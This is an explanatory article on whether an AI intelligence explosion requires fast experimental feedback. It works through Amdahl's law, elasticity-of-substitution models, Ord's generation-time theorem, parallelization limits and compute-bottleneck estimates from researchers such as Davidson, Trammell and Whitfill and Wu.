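# Does an intelligence explosion require fast experimental feedback in most research problems?

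## What the claim says

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) accelerates its own progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Many people who expect one also expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans. Some critics reply that researchers have to test their ideas, and that even a brilliant researcher has to wait for the result when a test takes months or years. They argue that AI could become superintelligent within months only if nearly every research problem on the way allowed quick tests and retries, and that many problems do not.

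Critics differ over which research problems they have in mind, and over how many of those would have to be quick.

### The explosion and its three loops

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) quotes the passage, in which Good gave no timetable.

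Later writers gave widely varying timetables. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "fast takeoff" as one that takes minutes, hours or days, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of weeks or less; Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes both. In a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, the group AI Impacts used a much looser test, that technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, 53% of respondents gave this at least an even chance. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that turns years of AI progress into months or less. Their group includes the computer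 scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The choice of timetable matters for slow experiments, because five years is long enough to run ten six-month trials in a row, while Bostrom's fast takeoff would be over before a single one finished.

All these definitions rest on a self-improvement loop, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build the next. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three such loops. The table gives the main delay in each loop and their very rough estimate of the chance that it would keep accelerating on its own once AI does all the work, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

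| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Research on algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new leading model; less for later adjustments | About 50% |
| Chip design | Research at companies that develop chips and chipmaking tools | Many months to bring a new technology into factories and make a stock of chips | About 65% |
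| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

They are thus least confident that the loop with the shortest delay would keep accelerating by itself. In one scenario they find fairly plausible, all three loops work together, and progress is at first no faster than AI progress in 2020–2024 but later becomes very fast. Slow steps in that scenario delay an intelligence explosion but don't prevent it.

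Most of the recent debate is about a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code, with no growth in computing hardware. Chan and colleagues focus on it partly because a developer can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

### Trials and generations

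The self-improvement loop is distinct from experimental feedback, which is what a researcher learns from trying an idea, but writers on this subject often call both a "feedback loop." For example, a baker working on a new sourdough mixes the dough one morning and tastes the loaf the next. The cycle time, from having the idea to knowing the result, is one day. With ten bowls, the baker can try ten recipes a day. This raises throughput, the number of trials completed in a given period, tenfold, but the cycle time is still one day.

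Whether the extra bowls help depends on the recipes. If the recipes are ten independent guesses, the baker learns in one day what would otherwise have taken ten. If each recipe depends on how the last loaf tasted, the trials are serial steps, which must wait for the results of earlier ones, and nine of the bowls stay empty. Neither case involves a self-improvement loop, because the loaves don't help bake the next ones.

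Experiments are part of the self-improvement loop in AI research. A team of people and AI systems runs many trials and trains a new model with the methods that worked, and the new model then joins the team. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time, by analogy with population growth and epidemics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) argues that earlier models of the process neglected it. The generation time can be long even when every experiment is short. If each trial takes an hour but the next model takes three months to train, that round takes at least three months. Other rounds are shorter, such as when an AI system improves the software through which it uses its tools, and some are far longer, such as when AI develops new processes for making chips.

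Ord shows that if the generation time never falls below some minimum, capabilities can grow no faster than they would if every round took that minimum time. This rules out growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each round may bring a larger improvement than the one before. But a minimum of years would be incompatible with an explosion that takes months.

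### A strong and a weak form

The claim about fast experiments has no founding text. Stronger and weaker versions of it appear in essays and papers on economic growth, AI governance and the value of real-world data.

In its strong form, the claim is that an intelligence explosion requires every key problem to be fast to test. A single essential problem with slow trials would then be a bottleneck that limits the whole process. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, The Gradient, 2023) makes a similar argument about economic growth. It argues that AI must transform all essential economic sectors and all essential steps of innovation, "not just some of them". In its example, research consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI does the summarising instantly, the next paper still has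 to wait for the pipetting. Slow trials are only one of the obstacles the article describes, along with regulation, robotics and knowledge that experts have never written down.

The weak form of the claim is that most of the relevant problems must be fast to test. A few slow ones do little harm if progress on the rest can make up for them. The writer Tom Reed comes close to this position in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), which assumes that an AI system cannot get good at most things without practice. But he thinks AI companies lack data from practice, which includes more than experimental results.

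The two forms require different evidence. A critic who uses the strong form to argue against an intelligence explosion needs only one problem that is slow to test and that AI cannot bypass. A defender can respond by finding a way to bypass it, which would show that it was not a key problem. The weak form requires a count, but it is not obvious what to count, because a hundred small problems with quick tests may matter less than one large problem without them. "Fast" also has to be defined relative to the length of the explosion. An explosion that lasts 26 weeks has room for thirteen successive two-week trials, but only two three-month trials.

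### Three readings of "relevant problem"

Much of the disagreement comes from a further ambiguity about which problems are relevant. They may be the problems that researchers must solve to make AI better at AI research, to make it superhuman in every field, or to change the physical world.

If the claim is about AI research, it bears on whether an intelligence explosion can happen at all. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay responding to Bostrom, applies it this way, objecting that scientific and engineering projects, including AI research, do not run on timescales of hours or days. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He writes that automating AI research "is all it takes" to start the feedback loops, which would mean that only one field has to be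 fast. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from software alone could overcome diminishing returns to research, where each advance tends to need more effort than the last. Chan and colleagues list time-intensive processes among four frictions that might slow the loop, and report that direct evidence on their importance is missing.

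The every-field reading concerns domain-general superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Reed defends the claim on this reading, arguing that most skills take slow practice in the real world and that AI which improved only inside a datacentre would only appear to be approaching superintelligence. Davidson disagrees. In an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he said he expected AI to find a learning method that carries over from one digital field to another. He thought a small sample of human-generated tasks might then be enough to check that the method works more widely.

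The technology writer Kevin Kelly stated the physical-world reading in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argued that thought alone cannot reveal how a cell ages. That takes experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Luuk uses this point to argue that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff through physical inventions must explain how the necessary tests could be finished quickly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the concern in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait, but expect better thinking to make many tests shorter or unnecessary.

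One can consistently accept the claim on one reading and reject it on another, and several of these writers do. Luuk thinks that slow tests would hold back physical invention but agrees that trial and error can be very fast in purely digital fields. Transformer found that the two camps mostly agree that sequential experiments would delay changes to the world, and counted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among those who concede this. Reed's essay is mainly about the spread of superintelligence to other fields and largely leaves open how fast automated AI research could go, but he told Transformer that a shortage of data would slow that research too.

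The physical-world reading is the easiest to defend and the least damaging to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Kelly could be right about all experiments with cells and particle colliders, and AI progress could still speed up in the way Chan and colleagues describe, though new medicines would come later than the AI that designed them.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 by searching the literature on recursive self-improvement and automated research, eight through workshops at two large machine learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Seven worked at frontier AI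 companies, which the study defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

They agreed most about the near future. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then at AI research, and goes from assistant to autonomous developer. Nearly all thought AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly, though the paper mentions one dissenter in one place and two in another. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Their forecasts diverged on what happens after AI becomes an autonomous developer, and sixteen gave technical reasons for doubting explosive growth.

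Staff at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. The company researchers said that they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One academic said that a colleague who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants explained the gap partly by saying that people inside the companies had watched old objections fail one after another. They also said that believers tend to move to those companies, that the companies have investors to impress, and that academic culture rewards criticism.

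The sample is too small, and too reliant on personal contacts, to estimate how common each view is in the field. One author coded the transcripts alone, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also became dated quickly. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development by itself, with people giving only broad oversight, in March 2026 and 26% by that August.

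The interviews are suggestive about experiments mainly because participants rarely raised the subject. Participants said computing power might limit automated AI research in eleven interviews, and data in five. Field and colleagues list no separate category for slow experiments. A doctoral student did mention them, but in biology, chemistry and drug discovery. The student said milestones in those fields would probably come later because proving that a new drug works can take months or years in the laboratory. The same student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to pretrain models (the long first phase of their training) within one or two years.

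## How much one slow step can hold back a fast process

Even in drug development, only part of the time is spent waiting. People also have to choose a compound, design the trial and analyse the results, and AI could do much of that work faster. How much sooner the drug would arrive depends on how much of the original time was spent waiting.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when some of them hoped to build faster machines by combining many processors. Processors can share some parts of a program but must run other parts in order. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that the parts which run in order limit what extra processors can achieve. The formula that now bears his name is:

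speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and k is how many times faster everything else becomes.

If a ten-month research project includes three months of unavoidable waiting, s is 0.3. AI that does the rest of the work 1,000 times faster shrinks the other seven months to about five hours. The three months of waiting remain, so the whole project runs only about 3.3 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would save only those five hours.

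| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Waiting matters more as the thinking gets faster. With AI that works ten times faster, cutting the waiting from 10% of the project to 1% raises the overall speed-up from 5.3 times to 9.2 times. With AI that works 1,000 times faster, the same cut raises it from about 10 times to 91 times. An intelligence explosion that fits five years of research into six months would be a tenfold speed-up, which is possible only if unavoidable waiting took up less than a tenth of the original five years.

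The formula assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort remains in AI-assisted work, cites a 1988 counterpoint by the computer scientist John Gustafson: people with faster machines can take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. If the project above still took ten months, AI could fit 7,000 months of thinking at the old speed into the seven months not spent waiting. That would help if the researchers had useful thinking to do before the results came in, such as planning for every possible outcome, but the results would not arrive any sooner.

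The term s can also represent something other than experiments. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, it represents the novel portion of a task, which people still do after AI has taken over the routine portion.

### When every problem has to be fast

The strong form of the claim concerns many problems at once. Suppose an intelligence explosion required solutions to 20 problems, and each independently had a 95% chance of being fast to test. The chance that all 20 are fast would be about 36%. If any 15 of the 20 were enough, the chance that enough are fast would be 99.97%.

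| Chance that each problem is fast | Chance that all 20 are fast | Chance that at least 15 are fast |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 36% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 1% | 80% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 42% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 2% |

Two people could therefore agree that each problem has an 80% chance of being fast, but one would put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 1% and the other at 80%, purely because the first thinks every problem is essential and the second thinks 15 fast ones are enough.

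None of these percentages is a forecast. The number 20 is arbitrary, and dividing the same research into 100 problems would lower the chance from 36% to 0.6%. The problems are also unlikely to be independent. If all 20 become fast with one invention, such as a very accurate simulator, and none do without it, the chance is 95% whether the explosion needs all 20 or only 15.

The calculation also assumes that any slow problem would prevent an intelligence explosion, whereas under Amdahl's law, how much a slow problem limits the overall speedup depends on how long researchers must wait for results. Slow trials also cause less delay if researchers can run them in parallel.

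### Can thought replace experiments?

Fast problems can make up for slow ones only if they are substitutes, so that progress on one can largely replace progress on another. If they are complements, more of one is of little use without the other. The same distinction applies to thought and experiments within a single problem. Economists often describe it with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights on thought (T) and experiments (E), it is:

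output = (½T^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The formula is undefined at exactly 1, but output approaches √(T × E) as σ approaches 1.

If thought and experiments both start at 1, output is also 1. Suppose thought, T, then increases while experiments stay fixed. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2/(1/T + 1). As T grows, 1/T shrinks towards zero, so output approaches 2 but never exceeds it. When σ is 2, ρ is ½ and the formula becomes (½√T + ½)². A hundredfold increase in thought then raises output to 5.5², or about 30.

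| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thought | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

In the row for an elasticity of 0.9, thought and experiments are complements and output has a ceiling, but that ceiling is 512 times the original output. Showing that the two are complements is therefore not enough. A critic also needs to show that the elasticity is well below 1, or that the ceiling is low for some other reason.

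In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones applies a similar formula to whole research programmes. He divides research into many tasks, some for people and some for machines, and asks what happens if the machines become extremely good. In his main example, the elasticity is 0.5, and machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of the research budget. Making them infinitely productive at their present tasks would speed up progress only 2.25 times. If AI did half of those tasks and the rest still depended on equipment such as centrifuges and telescopes, the speedup would be 1.44 times.

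Jones gets far larger numbers when AI also takes over work that people now do. If infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of the human tasks, research would be up to four times faster, and if it took over 90%, up to 225 times faster. He infers that superintelligence could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the work there is thinking, but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly. These figures cover the initial jump in progress for a given research budget and exclude any later gains from the self-improvement loop. Jones also assumed the elasticity of 0.5 rather than measuring it.

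*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of complementary tasks, of which AI can do a growing share but never all. The tasks left to people hold back the rest and so put a ceiling on what research can achieve, but the ceiling rises as their share shrinks. If the elasticity were 0.5, each halving of that share would quadruple the ceiling. An intelligence explosion is therefore possible in the model even though some tasks always remain slow.

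A software-driven intelligence explosion requires AI to improve fast enough in two ways: in the range of research tasks it can do, and in how much work it gets out of each unit of computing power. The slower of the two limits the overall pace. Tadepalli expresses each as a return to research, which has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Based on recent trends, the estimated return is 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations.

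The model covers researchers' work but not the computing power that experiments need, so the 49% doesn't account for slow trials. But the point about ceilings also applies to slow experiments. If AI could keep reducing the share of research that depends on them, they would limit research less and less.

### Ord's theorem on generation time

In the examples from Amdahl and Jones, AI speeds up research once, whereas each round of the self-improvement loop makes the next one more productive. Many economic models of this loop have a vertical asymptote, meaning that capability reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. A model with an asymptote can still describe very rapid growth well until the growth reaches some limit.

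These models treat improvement as continuous, like water filling a tank. Ord instead lets it arrive in rounds. However large the gain from each round, a finite number of finite gains can never add up to infinity. An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, and he proves that it occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
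- The gains in capability from all the rounds add up to infinity.

To meet the condition on generation times, the rounds must shrink fast enough that their total time is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps. Rounds that take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on total two years. If they instead take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, though very slowly.

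If the time per round shrinks too slowly, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gains. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of its current level, but capability is still finite at every date. In another, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to capability, yet capability reaches infinity on a finite date.

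He illustrates the idea with a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose AI researchers design faster computers and also run on them. Each doubling of computer speed makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and the total is:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

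Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more elaborate version, in which the cost of computing at first halves every four years and a steady budget buys more and more artificial computer scientists. His equations reached infinity after 4.6 to 21.5 years, depending on the budget. He noted that such infinities usually mean the equations are no longer valid. For a case that reached infinity in about 11 years, he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold.

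Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because testing the new computers takes that long. The first four rounds still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later round also takes three months.

| Time since the start | Speed if doublings always take 2 years | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
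| 3 years 9 months | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 6 years | 8 | – | 8,192 |

There is no longer an asymptote, but progress that originally took two years now takes three months, which is fast enough for an intelligence explosion. If the floor were one year, progress could never go faster than twice its original pace.

If the gains also increased, so that capability doubled in the first three-month round and then rose fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold in the next three rounds, it would grow about a thousandfold in the first year. If the pattern continued, capability would multiply by another 67 million in the second year.

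Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on generation times. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects such quick improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. Growth would then speed up while generation times fell, become fast but steady exponential growth near the floor, and eventually level off. He warns against finding this reassuring, because running AI research at just ten times its present speed would bring a decade of progress every year.

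Slow experiments affect generation time only when the next round needs their results.

### How far research can run in parallel

Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading AI developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at costs like today's. They also warn that the usual growth models may fail with so much labour, partly because some problems must be solved in sequence.

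Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, tries to model this limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The paper starts from a difference between research and ordinary production. A bakery can bake twice as much bread by doubling its ovens, bakers and flour, but a research group that does the same work twice has still made only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if the group can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

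In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers may less than double the rate of progress, because some work is duplicated. But each doubling still speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many researchers there already are, so with enough researchers progress can be arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

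They could do more at once if they had an accurate simulator of the production line. Trammell calls such aids "parallelization technology", which includes any tool or method that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as the systems AI companies use to coordinate teams of AI agents. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. What happens after AI automates research then depends on how quickly that technology improves.

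| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result once AI has automated research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research effort | An explosion, as in the standard models |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than the technological frontier | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Perhaps a higher growth rate, but no indefinite acceleration |

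It is hard to tell from history which case applies. Trammell thinks that researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to use them, so past progress reveals little about the limit that a much larger workforce would reach. Historical data could still count against an explosion. If AI algorithms had improved more slowly than the research effort behind them grew, there would be no explosion in his model or the standard ones.

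He gives two reasons why AI research cannot run entirely in parallel. Researchers have to coordinate, and experiments have what he calls serial depth, because some of their computations must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each experiment shorter.

A combination lock shows why adding researchers is a poor way to speed up serial steps. Suppose the lock has 12 dials with ten digits each, and a trial takes a week and reveals how many dials are correct, counting from the left. One researcher might need ten weeks for each dial, or 120 weeks for the lock. Ten researchers, each with an identical lock, can try every digit of a dial at once and finish in 12 weeks. Finishing in six weeks requires trying every combination of two dials at once, which takes 100 researchers. Finishing in three weeks requires trying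 every combination of four dials at once, which takes 10,000, so each of these halvings squares the number of researchers.

The same difficulty rules out building every possible AI model and keeping the best. Trammell considers models with ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, storing all the possible models with present technology would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

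Real research offers more clues than a combination lock, and good judgement can rule out most possibilities without a trial. How much this helps depends on the problem. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on the limits of parallel computation in machine learning, describes some problems as inherently serial, including certain physical systems and decisions that depend on the outcome of earlier ones.

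Coordination may be a smaller obstacle for AI than for people. New copies of an AI system can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together usefully. But copies of one model tend to share biases. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than human ones, and that the AI researchers' judgement could also improve much faster than people's. Better judgement would speed up research even if adding more researchers no longer did.

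Almost no one has studied how large these effects are. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to solve the same well-defined problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train NanoGPT, a small language model. The experiment would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and how much that limit rises with better coordination tools. Because NanoGPT is so small, the results would reveal more about coordination than about research in which a single trial takes months.

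### What follows for the strong and weak forms

For the weak form, the number of problems with fast feedback matters only to the extent that solving them can substitute for solving the slow ones. If 19 out of 20 problems have fast feedback, but AI cannot improve without solving the last one and its tests take ten years, the 19 are not enough for an intelligence explosion. Five fast problems might be enough if the other 15 concern medicines or materials that the self-improvement loop does not use.

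The strong form is too strict, because even a short explosion leaves time for some waiting. A better version would be that no essential chain of serial steps can take longer than the explosion, unless researchers can start it before the explosion begins.

The effect of a wait also depends on whether it happens once or in every round. In the Solomonoff example with a three-month floor, a single nine-month wait would delay everything after it by nine months, but progress would still reach eight times its original pace. If every round took at least nine months, progress could never exceed about 2.7 times its original pace.

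## AI software research, from hour-long experiments to training runs of months

Research on AI software has a reputation for fast feedback. A researcher changes the code that trains a model, trains a small test model with the new code, and compares it with one trained the old way. The trial runs on a computer and produces a score, such as the share of test questions the model answers correctly. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate this field before most others, partly because the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

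Some steps are much slower than others. AI companies publish little about how long their experiments take, so the times in the table are rough, except for the last, which comes from Chan and colleagues.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Changing the code | Minutes to hours |
| Small experiment, on a model far smaller than the leading ones | Minutes to a day |
| Large experiment, on a model closer to full size | Days to weeks |
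| Full training run of a leading model | Three months or more |

The length of an experiment depends partly on how many chips it gets. Suppose a full training run takes 90 days on 100,000 chips. An experiment that needs a thousandth as much computing would take 90 days on 100 chips, nine days on 1,000 chips, and about two hours on all 100,000. In practice the gain is smaller, because chips lose time communicating with each other. A company can therefore shorten most experiments by running fewer at once. A shortage of chips first limits how many experiments the company can finish in a given time, and it makes each one take longer only if the company spreads its chips thinly.

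Chan and colleagues list four frictions that might keep AI research from speeding up explosively: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that AI finds hard to take over, and processes that simply take time. They think AI could overcome all four, but describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed. Experiments matter most for the limits on computing power and the processes that take time.

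### Computing power for experiments

Experimental compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from what they use to train or run the final model. Sceptics argue that nobody can work out in advance which ideas will improve a model, so researchers have to try them. Millions of AI researchers could plan those trials better, but a fixed stock of chips would limit how many they could run. As the easy ideas run out, each advance would also take more trials than the last, so progress would slow.

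Epoch AI quantified this argument using an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment is about 0.7. If the same figure held for thought and computing power in AI research, and the two had equal weight, progress could never exceed about six times its present speed, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they became.

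Davidson works out that ceiling in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and argues that it is too low. Economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings from 2 to 100 times. These estimates usually come from periods when the ratio of workers to equipment changed only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers compared two imaginary companies, one whose researchers all match its median employee and one whose researchers all match its best. Their median guess was that the second would progress six times faster.

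An AI company that runs short of chips also has more alternatives than a washing-machine factory that runs short of equipment. It can test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising runs early, or work on improvements that need little computing, such as better prompts and tools. Davidson thinks only one of these routes has to work.

Davidson therefore puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, speed can't exceed 32 times its present level, but this ceiling has little effect at first. With 100 times as much thought, the formula gives 6 times the speed, compared with 10 times at an elasticity of 1. With 100,000 times as much thought, it gives 20 times the speed, compared with 316. He concludes that limited computing power would probably hold back an intelligence explosion only in its late stages. But he chose the range largely by judging which ceilings were plausible after talking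 to AI researchers, so his conclusion depends on that judgement.

Overall, he gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

### One dataset, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company-year, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the price of computing power and the amount used for research.

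The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. Companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee if it can easily replace researchers, but the ratio should have changed much less if the two work only in combination. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when researchers' pay rises 1% relative to the price of computing power.

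The first version of the analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that computing power and researchers are strong substitutes. If so, an intelligence explosion could plausibly happen on a fixed stock of chips, as long as ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly.

The second version assumed that researchers learn from experiments close in size to the leading AI models. It gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

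The two versions give different results because a unit of computing became cheaper while a near-full-size experiment became more expensive. Leading models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than pay. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. Buyers who spend a larger share of their money on something as it gets cheaper are probably using it to replace something else, but if they do so as it gets more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

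Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The first has better data behind it, but adding the size of the leading models to the analysis changed the elasticity, which shouldn't have happened if the first were correct.

The data on research computing are the weakest. A news report estimated that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of near-full-size experiments each company could afford never changes in their data. Davidson believes that the number the world could run has fallen significantly over the past ten years. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the number also fell within these companies, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

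### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Suppose a company trains its leading model with 1,000 units of computing and has 300 units for experiments. A useful experiment takes 10 units, so the company can run 30. Its AI researchers then make the algorithms ten times more efficient. If an experiment on a model of the old quality is still useful, it now takes one unit, and the company can run 300 on the same chips.

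But the company also uses the new algorithms to train a much better model with its 1,000 units. If a useful experiment has to keep pace with that model, it still takes 10 units, and the company can run only 30. In that case, only more chips can increase the number of experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, software alone could then cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved. They find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one too.

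There is good evidence that researchers can predict some properties of large models from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that before training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted some of its properties from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. With enough intelligence, AI researchers might learn to extrapolate further.

Other discoveries seem to depend on model size. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) asks whether researchers could have invented reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Models that small may be too weak for such methods to show any effect. Chan and colleagues point to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when computing power is high but relatively small ones when it is low. A researcher who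 tested it only on small models could have underrated it.

Davidson replies that near-full-size experiments became scarcer over the past decade, but progress in algorithms didn't slow. This is evidence against the scarcity of such experiments tightly limiting progress. It is weaker evidence about a period with no new chips, because total computing power grew enormously over that decade and researchers could keep trying ideas at sizes nobody had reached before.

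A company could also avoid the problem by training smaller models. The reply to the commenter in *Slow corporations* suggests that automated researchers might aim for a final model that takes about a thousandth of the training compute of the largest they could train. This would set them back slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress at the usual pace, but they could then run many experiments at close to the final model's size. If this made research 20 times faster, they would make up the loss in a few months.

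Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have responded by having models attempt math and programming problems, checking the answers automatically, and training on the successful attempts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI would eventually have to produce better data than any human could, and that this requirement would slow an explosion but not stop it.

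### Training runs that take months

Training a leading model usually starts with pretraining, the long phase in which it acquires most of its capabilities. A shorter phase, post-training, then develops particular skills and shapes the model's behaviour. Adding AI researchers doesn't shorten a pretraining run unless they find a more efficient way to train. If each model can design a successor only slightly better than itself, and each successor takes months to train, training could take up most of the time in the self-improvement loop.

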